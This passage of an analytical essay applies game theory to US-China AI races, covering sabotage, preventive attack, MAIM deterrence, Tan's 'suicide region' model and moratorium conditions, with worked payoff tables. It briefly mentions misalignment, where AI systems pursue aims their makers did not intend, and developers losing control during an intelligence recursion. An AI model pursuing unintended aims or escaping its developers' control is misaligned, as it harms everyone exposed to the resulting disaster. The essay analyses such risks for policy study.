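Root next adds "wonder weapons", which a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence might make possible. In the example, such weapons would make the gap between the states matter more. If the gap counts double, a lone saboteur's payoff rises from 3.5 to 4.5, and its victim gets −0.5.

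Root's second addition is repeated play, which usually makes cooperation easier. When the gap counts double, a state that sabotages gets 4.5 once and then 1 in each later round, because its rival sabotages too. Steady cooperation gives it 3 in every round. Cooperation can last if the later rounds make up at least 43 per cent of the total value.

Root finds that repetition instead makes competition worse. One way this could happen is if an early advantage becomes permanent. Suppose a state that sabotages first has an even chance of getting a wonder weapon and keeping its payoff of 4.5 in every later round, because its rival can no longer respond. Cooperation now requires the later rounds to make up 86 per cent of the value. If the chance is above 57 per cent, no amount of patience can sustain cooperation. The threat of later punishment fails, as it does between Fearon's gunslingers, because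 the victim of a successful first move cannot retaliate.

Root finds that the third addition, the possibility of "preemptive strikes", also increases instability. In bargaining theory, a strike to stop a rival's breakthrough would be called preventive, but both preventive and preemptive motives are likely to be present here. A state that expects mutual sabotage gets a payoff of 1 in every round, so it would prefer any strike that left it with more than 1 on average. It also knows that its rival can make the same calculation, which is a reason to strike first.

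Only the last game moves towards cooperation. In it, Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both states, including misuse, the spread of the technology to others, and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. These risks could create conditions for the two states to cooperate on nonproliferation. In the example, suppose sabotage by either state makes both programmes more hurried and secretive, which adds to these risks. If each state's sabotage adds an expected loss of more than 1.5 for each of them, neither wants to sabotage, whatever the other does.

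The final game reverses the result of the first, so the outcome depends heavily on how large the shared risk is compared with the advantage of being ahead. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each state. Game theory alone cannot decide between this view and Root's opening dilemma, because they rest on different judgements about the payoffs.

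### Who would attack whom

Attack moves are still unusual in models of AI races between states. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader and a follower each choose to pause or advance. Each most prefers to advance while the other pauses, and prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race. Without an agreement, both advance. Two assumptions keep the game small. An advancing programme cannot stop until the round is over, and nobody can punish a state that has already broken out. An attack would be a way to stop a programme mid-advance.

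States in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also choose only between racing and pausing. The paper calls the situation in which both race "Preemption", although neither attacks. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears losing control of the technology, and the laggard races to overtake it. By the paper's definitions, if the winner takes everything and the lead and the uncertainty are both 0.2, Subversion occurs when the harm to each state from an uncontrolled AI is between about 0.7 and 1.6 times the value of a safe victory.

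The laggard improves its odds by racing against such a cautious leader. A leader that could attack might prefer to stop the laggard by force. Although the leader is the stronger side, this would still be a preventive attack, because it would aim to keep a rival from catching up. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from three scenarios that preventive war is unlikely. But they think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

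In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state is about to gain an overwhelming advantage, and its weaker rival decides whether to start a preventive conflict. This is the rival's only move, so the rival cannot try to win the race itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a first strike only in a comparison between the AI race and a nuclear standoff.

### Sabotage as a substitute for war

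A state that fears a rising rival can act against it without going to war, for example by imposing sanctions, carrying out cyberattacks or supporting the rival's enemies. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, studies low-level military operations of this kind and argues that they can avert a preventive war, although many scholars and officials consider them destabilising.

The example of a declining state from the theory of shifting power shows how. B would win a war now with probability 0.5, war reduces each state's payoff by 0.2, and 90 per cent of the value comes after the shift. If B does nothing, its later chance of winning falls to 0.3. Even if A gives B everything before the shift, peace is worth only 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.19 to B. Suppose B can also hassle A, which reduces each state's payoff by 0.015 and slows A's rise, so B's later chance falls only to 0.45.

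| B's choice | B's payoff | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A's rise | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Go to war now | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hassle A | 0.31 | 0.66 |

B would go to war if it could not hassle A. Because it can, it hassles instead, which leaves A much better off than a war would. A would prefer to rise undisturbed, but B would not allow that.

The two states could avoid the losses from hassling if A promised B 0.31 and kept 0.69, but B could not trust the promise. Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, argues that this is why low-level conflicts persist. Both states have reason to give up hassling permanently, but they know that doing so might cause a preventive war, because the rising state cannot commit to later concessions.

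Limited conflict may also help when B is unsure what A wants. In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder study a rising state with private information and argue that the possibility of limited conflict can help that state credibly reassure its rival.

### When better sabotage makes matters worse

Hassling is less reassuring when the rising state does not know how good its rival is at it. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) models a state that chooses how fast to rise and a rival that can accept this, hassle or go to war. Only the rival knows how well it can hassle. The paper finds that a greater ability to hassle can lead to worse outcomes.

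A simplified version of the previous example shows one way this could happen. Suppose A can rise slowly, leaving B a 0.43 chance of winning later, or quickly, leaving B a 0.36 chance. If B can hassle, it can raise either figure by 0.1, but doing so reduces its own payoff by 0.03. For simplicity, hassling does no other damage to A.

| A's choice | If B cannot hassle | If B can hassle |
|---|---|---|
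| Rise slowly | B accepts and A gets 0.69 | B hassles and A gets 0.60 |
| Rise quickly | B goes to war and A gets 0.30 | B hassles and A gets 0.67 |

A rises quickly if it thinks B is more than about 86 per cent likely to be able to hassle. At 80 per cent, A rises slowly and there is no war. At 90 per cent, A rises quickly, and there is a 10 per cent chance that B cannot hassle and goes to war. A gains little by holding back against a rival that can hassle, because that rival hassles anyway. A also has less fear of provoking such a rival into war, because it can hassle instead.

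Neither version of the example includes a technology that could harm both states. In Schram's models, A's rise threatens B, and slowing it helps B. In an AI race, sabotage may also change how careful the leader is. In Armstrong's race, halving the lead halves the leader's safety. With an enmity of 0.5, sabotage that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would reduce the laggard's payoff from 0.2 to 0.1, even if the sabotage used none of its resources.

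This suggests that the effect of limited sabotage depends on what it slows down. Sabotage that only narrows the gap gives the leader a reason to cut corners on safety, but sabotage that stops the most dangerous work or persuades the leader to negotiate could help both sides.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument that threats of sabotage could keep the peace. It predicts that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly all intellectual work. It also predicts that fear of sabotage would discourage such attempts. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

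Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. They expect that the only state with superintelligence would develop new weapons so quickly that it might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They write that an American promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure Russia. This is a commitment problem with a very large shift in power. They think the shift would most likely come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Because the developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, even its allies would have reason to be alarmed.

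Hendrycks and Khoja call the sabotage they expect "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the term for it in bargaining theory is "prevention".

### Whether the threat would deter

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that a state might go ahead despite a credible threat, because it would lose about as much by giving up its programme as by having rivals destroy it. David Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would harm a determined racer enough to deter it.

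To see how much this objection matters, suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 1 to a state, and holding back along with its rivals is worth 0.5. If its rivals stop the bid, the state ends up somewhat worse off than if it had held back. The table shows how likely the rivals must be to stop the bid before it is no longer worth making.

| How much worse off a stopped state is than one that held back | Chance of being stopped needed to deter it |
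|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% |

The first row describes Rehman and colleagues' case. If failing leaves the state no worse off than not trying, it may as well try, unless it is certain to be stopped. In practice failure would leave it worse off, because frontier AI requires hardware worth billions of dollars, which the state could have spent elsewhere. A bid that might end in disaster even without interference would also be worth less than 1, and so easier to deter. The objection is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it shows that a threat that does little more than stop the programme has to be very reliable.

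Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend resources protecting its programme, which would slow it down. If its rivals threatened sabotage only over the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, it would have a reason to choose safer ones. And if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn that it was hostile. The incentive to choose safer methods seems to me the most important of these effects, because it could reduce the chance of disaster as well as the chance of dominance.

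*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world of mutual threats of sabotage probably safer than an international arms race, but warns that countries could still build misaligned systems and cause a catastrophe.

### Whether a state would carry it out

The threat also has to be one that a state would want to carry out. In the illustration at the start, the laggard gained only 0.05 by striking and would not have struck if the cost had been slightly higher. A government might fear that the target would retaliate, or that the attack would start a war over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would already make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

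In a critique published soon after *Superintelligence Strategy*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and the ability to tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage would stop the project itself, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. A state may fear sabotage even if it would never learn who was responsible.

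That is a fair reply about stopping the project, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to escalate in steps, starting with mild interference and threatening worse, so that each step communicates growing alarm. A state that mistakes sabotage for an accident will not recognize the warning, and one that cannot tell who did it will not know whose demands to meet. A bluffing state also loses little by carrying out mild and deniable acts, so by Fearon's reasoning they are weak evidence that a state is willing to do more.

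### Whether rivals would see the danger in time

Abecassis also argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If rivals have a 20 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the project in any given month, their chance is 74 per cent over six months and 93 per cent over a year. If deterrence requires the 83 per cent in the second row of the table, the recursion would have to take about eight months. Both sides could therefore be right about deterrence, given their own assumptions about speed.

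Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a decisive lead is likely, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could quickly become a huge one if AI took over the research. This would make the threat of sabotage more necessary but leave less time to use it.

Poor information could also lead to attacks on projects that pose no immediate threat. Rehman and colleagues worry about premature sabotage based on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar point about sudden advances that rivals don't foresee. Similarly, in models of hidden arming, a state sometimes attacks a rival that was not arming. Better access might not solve this problem, since even METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of Anthropic's internal data.

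Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but attribute them to the race rather than to MAIM. They argue that rivals would have reasons to attack even if no one had named the situation, and that MAIM includes measures to make mistakes less likely, such as inspections of data centres and talks about which activities would provoke a response. I think they are right about the motive to attack, but their argument is less convincing about an announced policy of sabotage, which could itself lead states to hide their programmes. They advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But a government also has to keep out thieves and terrorists, and a rival may not be able to tell whom the defences are meant to stop.

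### Clear and unclear limits

Several critics say that MAIM lacks redlines, clear limits that a state knows it must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is such a limit, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. They cite American generals who have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

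The example is suggestive, but rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons. A vague limit also resembles the situation in *When Deterrence Fails*, where the rising state has to guess how fast it can rise and sometimes guesses wrong. Vagueness may keep a cautious state well short of the limit, but a bolder one may take the chance. A government knows when it is attacking a power grid, but AI research has no such obvious boundary, because AI already helps with the research and may take it over gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a term as broad as "AGI" would be useless as a threshold, and they want continuing talks to make the limits clearer.

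### If sabotage stops working

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues in favor of deterrence that both sides slow down if each can sabotage the other, whereas in a race each side tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up. But this deterrence may not last, because AI could improve surveillance and security so much that covert sabotage becomes impossible. Deterrence would then depend on threats of missile attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

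Schram's theory raises the same concern. In the earlier example, B narrowly prefers hassling to war, and goes to war if it can no longer hassle. Hendrycks and Khoja expect something similar of countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, which might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their models. A leader that made its programme immune to sabotage might therefore face a worse attack, unless it could also protect itself against that.

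Some critics would rather reduce what a state has to fear from losing the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for advanced AI however it develops, partly by finding ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

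In the two-team race, such preparations would work like the leader's concessions. If they raised the laggard's payoff in a safe defeat from 0.5 to 0.6, the laggard would no longer gain by striking. The laggard could make these preparations itself, so it would not have to trust the leader's promises. But if superintelligence would let its owner overcome even a nuclear deterrent, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, the preparations might not raise that payoff much.

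## How the costs of conflict change the choice

A state deciding whether to race, wait or attack faces three costs that models often merge. The first is the damage from war, which states suffer only if one of them attacks. The second is the damage from an AI disaster, which all states suffer, even those that never deployed anything. The third is the expense of racing, which the racers pay for as long as the race goes on. The conflict costs in Fearon's theory are the damage from war, and raising them generally discourages an attack. An expensive race can encourage an attack, and researchers disagree about whether the prospect of a worse disaster would make states more careful.

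### The damage from war

A declining state B deciding whether to start a preventive war compares its payoff from attacking now, p₁ − c, with its payoff from peace. Suppose again that B has an even chance of winning now and that 90 per cent of the value comes after the shift in power. The table shows how the comparison changes as the cost of war, c, rises, for a very large shift and a smaller one.

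| Cost of war to B (c) | Payoff from attacking now | Peace, if B's chance falls to 0.05 | Peace, if B's chance falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.145 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In both columns, B no longer gains from attacking once c reaches 0.4, meaning that war would cost B 40 per cent of everything at stake. When B's chance falls to 0.05, almost every increase in the cost of war counts fully against attacking. When it falls only to 0.3, raising the cost from 0 to 0.3 cuts B's gain from attacking only from 0.13 to 0.10. A higher cost of war also weakens B's position after the shift, because A can then demand more before B would rather fight. The cost of war therefore does little to deter the declining state until it approaches what that state could still hope to win later.

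The result changes if A is willing to leave B a larger share. Under Powell's condition, A can promise B everything that A could not secure for itself by fighting, and this amount grows with the cost of war to A. If B's chance of winning falls to 0.05 and war has the same cost, c, for both states, war is unavoidable only when c is below about 0.19. When c is between 0.19 and 0.4, whether B attacks depends on how much A is willing to leave it.

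A strike on a rival's data centres might do limited damage itself, so most of its expected cost could come from the risk of escalation. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the strike itself costs B 0.1, and a nuclear war would cost B 10. A 3 per cent chance of nuclear war then raises the expected cost of attacking to 0.4, which is enough to stop B. If the prize were worth twice as much and the damage stayed the same, the expected cost would be only 0.2 of the prize's value, and B would attack.

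### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

Investors who can delay an irreversible decision often should, because they may learn something that saves them from an expensive mistake. Economists call this the option value of waiting, and it can lead even competing firms to hold back. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China are speeding up AI development instead, although many of those involved warn of catastrophe. (The paper has also circulated as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.)

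In Tan's model, a state that deploys artificial general intelligence, or AGI, pays a cost I. With probability π the system works and brings its owner a prize worth V. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. In the winner-takes-all version, the other state gets nothing even if the system works. The payoffs are therefore

deploying: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D.

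The expected damage from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because the disaster strikes a state whether it deploys or waits. A state that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't therefore compares only the remaining terms, and deploys when πV > I, or V > I/π. D does not appear in this condition, so by this reasoning a disaster ten times as bad would not make the state more cautious.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state is considering a first strike on its rival's arsenal, and π is now the chance that the strike destroys the arsenal before the rival can retaliate. If the strike fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. If the state does not strike, deterrence holds and its payoff is 0. It therefore strikes only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than 0. The prize at which it becomes willing to strike is

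V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

The table gives both thresholds for I = 1 and π = 0.9.

| Damage (D) | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 112.2 | 1.1 |

The "suicide region" of the title is the range of prizes large enough to make a state deploy but too small to make deployment worthwhile. Suppose the prize is 5 and D is 100. Deploying is worth 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, and letting the rival deploy is worth −10. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed and each got 0. Deploying has a positive value only if the prize exceeds 12.2, the same figure as in the nuclear case. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until the prize exceeded 23.3.

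A state that trusts its own system more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of working and its rival's has an 89 per cent chance. If D is 100, going first reduces the expected damage by 1, which offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy for a prize of almost any size. If D is 1,000, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point has the same effect. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". Because it grows with D, a worse potential disaster gives the state more reason to race.

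Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. They could make the deploying state liable for damage or guarantee the loser a share of the prize. With D at 100, the loser's share would have to be about 48 per cent for the states to wait as long as the planner would. The winner would then have to hand over almost half of a decisive advantage, which raises the commitment problem again.

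### What waiting can change

D drops out because Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy at the same level of risk. If the rival might also hold back, waiting has some chance of avoiding the disaster. With the prize at 5 again and D at 100, deploying is worth −6.5, while waiting is worth −10 if the rival deploys and 0 if it holds back. Waiting is therefore better if the rival is more than 35 per cent likely to hold back. With D at 1,000, that threshold falls to 3.5 per cent. A worse disaster does make restraint easier in this case, because a state can wait with less confidence that its rival will hold back.

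In the nuclear comparison, Tan assumes the opposite about the rival, that it will not attack a state that does not strike. If a state were sure that its rival was about to attack, waiting would not prevent the war, and the state might strike first no matter how destructive the war would be. So the two thresholds differ partly because the states expect different things from their rivals.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Each of two countries either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates, and both bear a shared loss if either accelerates. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70 per cent chance of coming first. If its rival is accelerating, a country bears the shared loss whatever it does, so it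 accelerates too. If its rival is not accelerating, doing so raises the country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, but also causes the shared loss.

When the shared loss from a disaster is below 1.6, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other. Above 1.6, each accelerates only if it expects the other to. A large enough loss therefore makes restraint possible, but the countries must also trust each other to hold back. Similarly, shared risks make cooperation possible in Root's last game.

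Tan's own formula also implies that the danger falls over time, since π rises as safety research continues. If ten years of research lower the risk of disaster to 10 per cent, an eleventh year lowers it to 7.9 per cent. With D at 100, that year is worth about 2 to each state, and with D at 1,000 it is worth about 20. But the states get this benefit only if both wait.

A leader may be able to lower the risk by itself. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that has not gone beyond what safety research can handle keeps both firms safe by slowing to the pace of that research, at least until its rival overtakes it. A leader that has already gone further has to let the research catch up first, and the risk continues until it does. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader is level with safety research and slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. Racing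 throughout is worth 0.3448 to the leader, while slowing down until the rival draws level is worth 0.3396. The leader therefore races, but it would slow down if the risk were higher.

In the same model, a laggard cannot lower the current risk by pausing, because its systems are not the most advanced. So Tan's assumption that waiting does nothing is more plausible for a laggard than for a leader.

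The other assumption is that nobody can retaliate, which Tan defends by arguing that a state with a working AGI would completely dominate its rival. Even if so, the rival could attack while the system is being developed. The cost of such an attack falls only on the state that tries to deploy, so it does not cancel out when the state compares deploying with not deploying. Suppose trying to deploy brings a 20 per cent chance of an attack that costs the state 50 but does not stop it. The expected cost is 10, and the prize needed to justify deployment rises from 1.1 to 12.2. Making the deploying state liable for a disaster has the same kind of effect in Tan's equations.

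The threat may also become more credible as the disaster gets worse, because the danger gives a distrustful state a reason to attack, even though it gives two rivals who trust each other a reason to wait. In the earlier example, state B's chance of winning a war was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.05. Peace was worth 0.1 to B, so it attacked if war would cost it less than 0.4. If the rising state's AI also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost B twice the value of everything at stake, and a war would end the programme whoever won, peace is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. B then attacks if war would cost it less than 0.6.

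### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Tan about a similar contest. Its two countries each choose once between racing and a moratorium. Besides the frontrunner's lead, the outcome depends on three quantities:

- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
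- The technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects who wins.
- The harm from an uncontrolled AI, here called h, is measured against the value of a safe victory. If the winner takes everything, a harm of 2 means that a disaster is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.

Earlier models restrict this last quantity. In Armstrong's model, a disaster is exactly as bad as the worst possible defeat, so h is 0. Stafford and colleagues make disaster worse than defeat. On this scale, their enmity of 0.9 corresponds to a harm of 0.1, and 0.3 corresponds to a harm of 2.3.

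In the model, if a racing country wins, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A country that has adopted a moratorium runs no such risk. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. The paper acknowledges that such forecasts are very uncertain.

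Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a country also prefers to pause when

h > (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

If the rival races, the country still prefers to pause when

h > (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

The table applies these conditions to two equal countries when the winner takes everything.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Harm needed to pause if the rival pauses | Harm needed to pause if the rival races |
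|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 53 |

These figures help to reconcile the paper with Tan's. When uncertainty is 0.2 and both countries race, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. If one pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 32 per cent, but the chance of disaster falls to about 10 per cent, because a careful country might still win. Pausing alone is therefore worth the lower chance of winning if the harm is large enough. As uncertainty shrinks, a country that pauses alone becomes almost certain to lose, so pausing hardly affects the risk. The figure in the last column then grows without limit, which is Tan's result. The figure in the middle column never rises above 2.3, so two countries that expect each other to pause can still do so.

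The next table shows which levels of harm produce each outcome as the frontrunner's lead varies, with uncertainty fixed at 0.2. It uses the paper's names for the outcomes.

| Lead | Both race ("Preemption") | Both race or both pause ("Trust") | Only the laggard races ("Subversion") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.2 | – | Above 2.2 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.70 | – | 0.70 to 1.6 | Above 1.6 |
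| 0.4 | – | – | Below 2.1 | Above 2.1 |

When the countries are equal, each will pause only if it expects the other to. A frontrunner with a large lead doesn't need that assurance, because it can pause and still expect to win, but the laggard may then race to catch up. The harm needed to guarantee that both pause is lowest, at 1.3, when the lead is about 0.12. A smaller winner's advantage (W) also makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, equal countries can both pause at a harm of 0.23 and will certainly do so above 1.2.

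The results depend more on how much performance a country gains by accepting a risk than on the size of the risk. In the model, a country that accepts a 15 per cent risk gains 0.15 in performance, and equal countries can pause together once the harm reaches 0.76. If a country accepted a 5 per cent risk and gained 0.05, the harm would have to reach 1.2. If it gained 0.15 for the same 5 per cent risk, the harm would have to reach 4.3. Governments that believe they can race fairly safely will therefore find a moratorium much less attractive, even if they agree about how bad a disaster would be.

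The term "moratorium" is also too strong, because a country that pauses in this model can still win the race, with an AI that is certain to be safe. A country that had really stopped development could not win, so the model describes very careful development better than a ban. The argument that self-interest can favour restraint still holds, but a government that expected a pause to leave it with no AI would need a stronger reason to accept one.

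The paper argues that the perceived harm is rising, citing open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. These show concern, but not how governments weigh a disaster against defeat, which is the comparison that matters in the model. Tan cites growing investment by the United States and China as evidence that the race is continuing despite such concern.

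### When peace is expensive

The models above mostly ignore the ongoing expense of the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing to develop faster. Tan's states pay a one-time expense, I, when they deploy, so a higher I makes them wait. An expense they had to keep paying until someone won would make them deploy sooner, since finishing the race would end it.

*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) uses the term "costly peace" for cases in which peace leaves both sides worse off than war would, as when two states spend heavily on deterring each other. Fearon's argument that some agreement is always better than war assumes that keeping the peace takes few resources.

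Suppose each state spends a share k of the total value at stake on the race for as long as it continues, and a war would cost each state c but end the race for good. Peace leaves the two states with 1 − 2k between them, and war leaves them with 1 − 2c. If k is larger than c, no peaceful division can give both states as much as they would expect from war. If c is 0.2, this happens only when each state spends more than a fifth of the total value on the race. If a war had only an even chance of ending the race, the threshold would be two fifths. A strike that only delayed a programme would save even less, because both states would soon be spending again.

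Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, add trade to this comparison. In their model, war ends trade and can be destructive, but it also secures the winner's gains and removes the need to arm later. Countries that gain a lot from trading with each other therefore have more to lose by fighting, even if arming is expensive.

*Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* (Coe and Dalton, 2023) compares military spending with the costs of wars, estimated from case studies and data on battle deaths, and concludes that arming costs more in total. This can be true even if a war is far more expensive for the states that fight it, because most states arm most of the time and few are at war. The finding therefore doesn't mean that war is usually the cheaper choice.

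Stafford and colleagues leave the cost of effort out of their race model but discuss what would happen if they included it. If this cost were high enough, a state might try to end the race by deploying its technology despite the risk. In their version of costly peace, a state escapes the cost of competing through reckless deployment rather than an attack.

They expect this to be rare, for two reasons. A state may struggle to redirect a large share of its resources into a research race, because much of what it has is suited to other uses. And a state that finds one technology too expensive can usually invest in another or seek an advantage elsewhere. They could not find a historical case in which research spending became unsustainable. The heavy burdens came from producing weapons and maintaining forces, as with metal-clad warships in the nineteenth century and nuclear weapons in the twentieth.

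AI fits the first reason less well than most technologies, because developers can turn money into progress by buying chips and electricity. Building data centres on a national scale is more like building a fleet than funding a laboratory. But unlike a missile, a data centre can also earn money. Abraham and colleagues include such earnings in a longer version of their game, where countries receive returns in every round before AGI arrives. If those returns cover much of the spending, the net cost of the race is lower than its budget.

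If the race is expensive, the states also have a reason to agree on a slower one, which would save money without destroying anything. The expense gives them a reason for war or reckless deployment only if they cannot trust each other to keep that agreement.

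## Whether an AI race meets the conditions for preventive attack

A declining state has reason to attack if it expects to lose a great deal of power, if an attack would prevent that loss, and if it can bear the consequences of attacking. The examples so far use assumed values for all three. A government thinking of attacking a rival's AI programme would have to estimate them from little evidence.

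In their study for RAND, Burdette and Demelash list four variables that shape the pressure for a preventive attack: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. The first three match quantities in the example of a declining state, whose chance of winning falls from p₁ to p₂ and whose cost of fighting is c. The example has no symbol for the fourth because it assumes that the stronger state will take everything it can. A state that expects a milder rival has less to fear from the same loss of power.

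*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* describes war as unlikely but argues that the odds of an attack rise if leaders believe artificial general intelligence (AGI) will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds are highest if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

### How far power would shift

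Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power that far. He argues that AI is unlikely to give one nuclear power much ability to conquer or coerce another. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned.

A state that used AI to double its economy would be stronger in a conventional war, but it might still lose a confrontation with another nuclear power. North Korea, for example, has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. North Korea does not need one because it can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating the invader's army. Fearon compares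 conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. If the enemy has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives.

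The attacker could simulate such a plan but not test it. The simulations would rest on many assumptions, and the attacker's leaders would have no good way to tell whether a more intelligent machine had produced a more accurate forecast. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its method of attack by tossing a coin, which no AI could predict. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

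Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. A state that feared for its deterrent could also hide weapons near an enemy's ports or inside the enemy's territory before a war.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues more confidently that a first strike could become technically feasible. Such a strike would need large networks of surveillance satellites, missile defences in space and more accurate weapons. The technology for all three is known, but it is now too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale. AI might cut the cost by orders of magnitude if it automated most of the research and engineering. Better defences would also let the attacker tolerate an imperfect strike, as the next table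 shows for an enemy with 100 weapons. The numbers are invented, and the calculation again assumes that every attempt is independent.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that at least one gets through, with no defence | The same, if defences stop 90% of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 39% |
| 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

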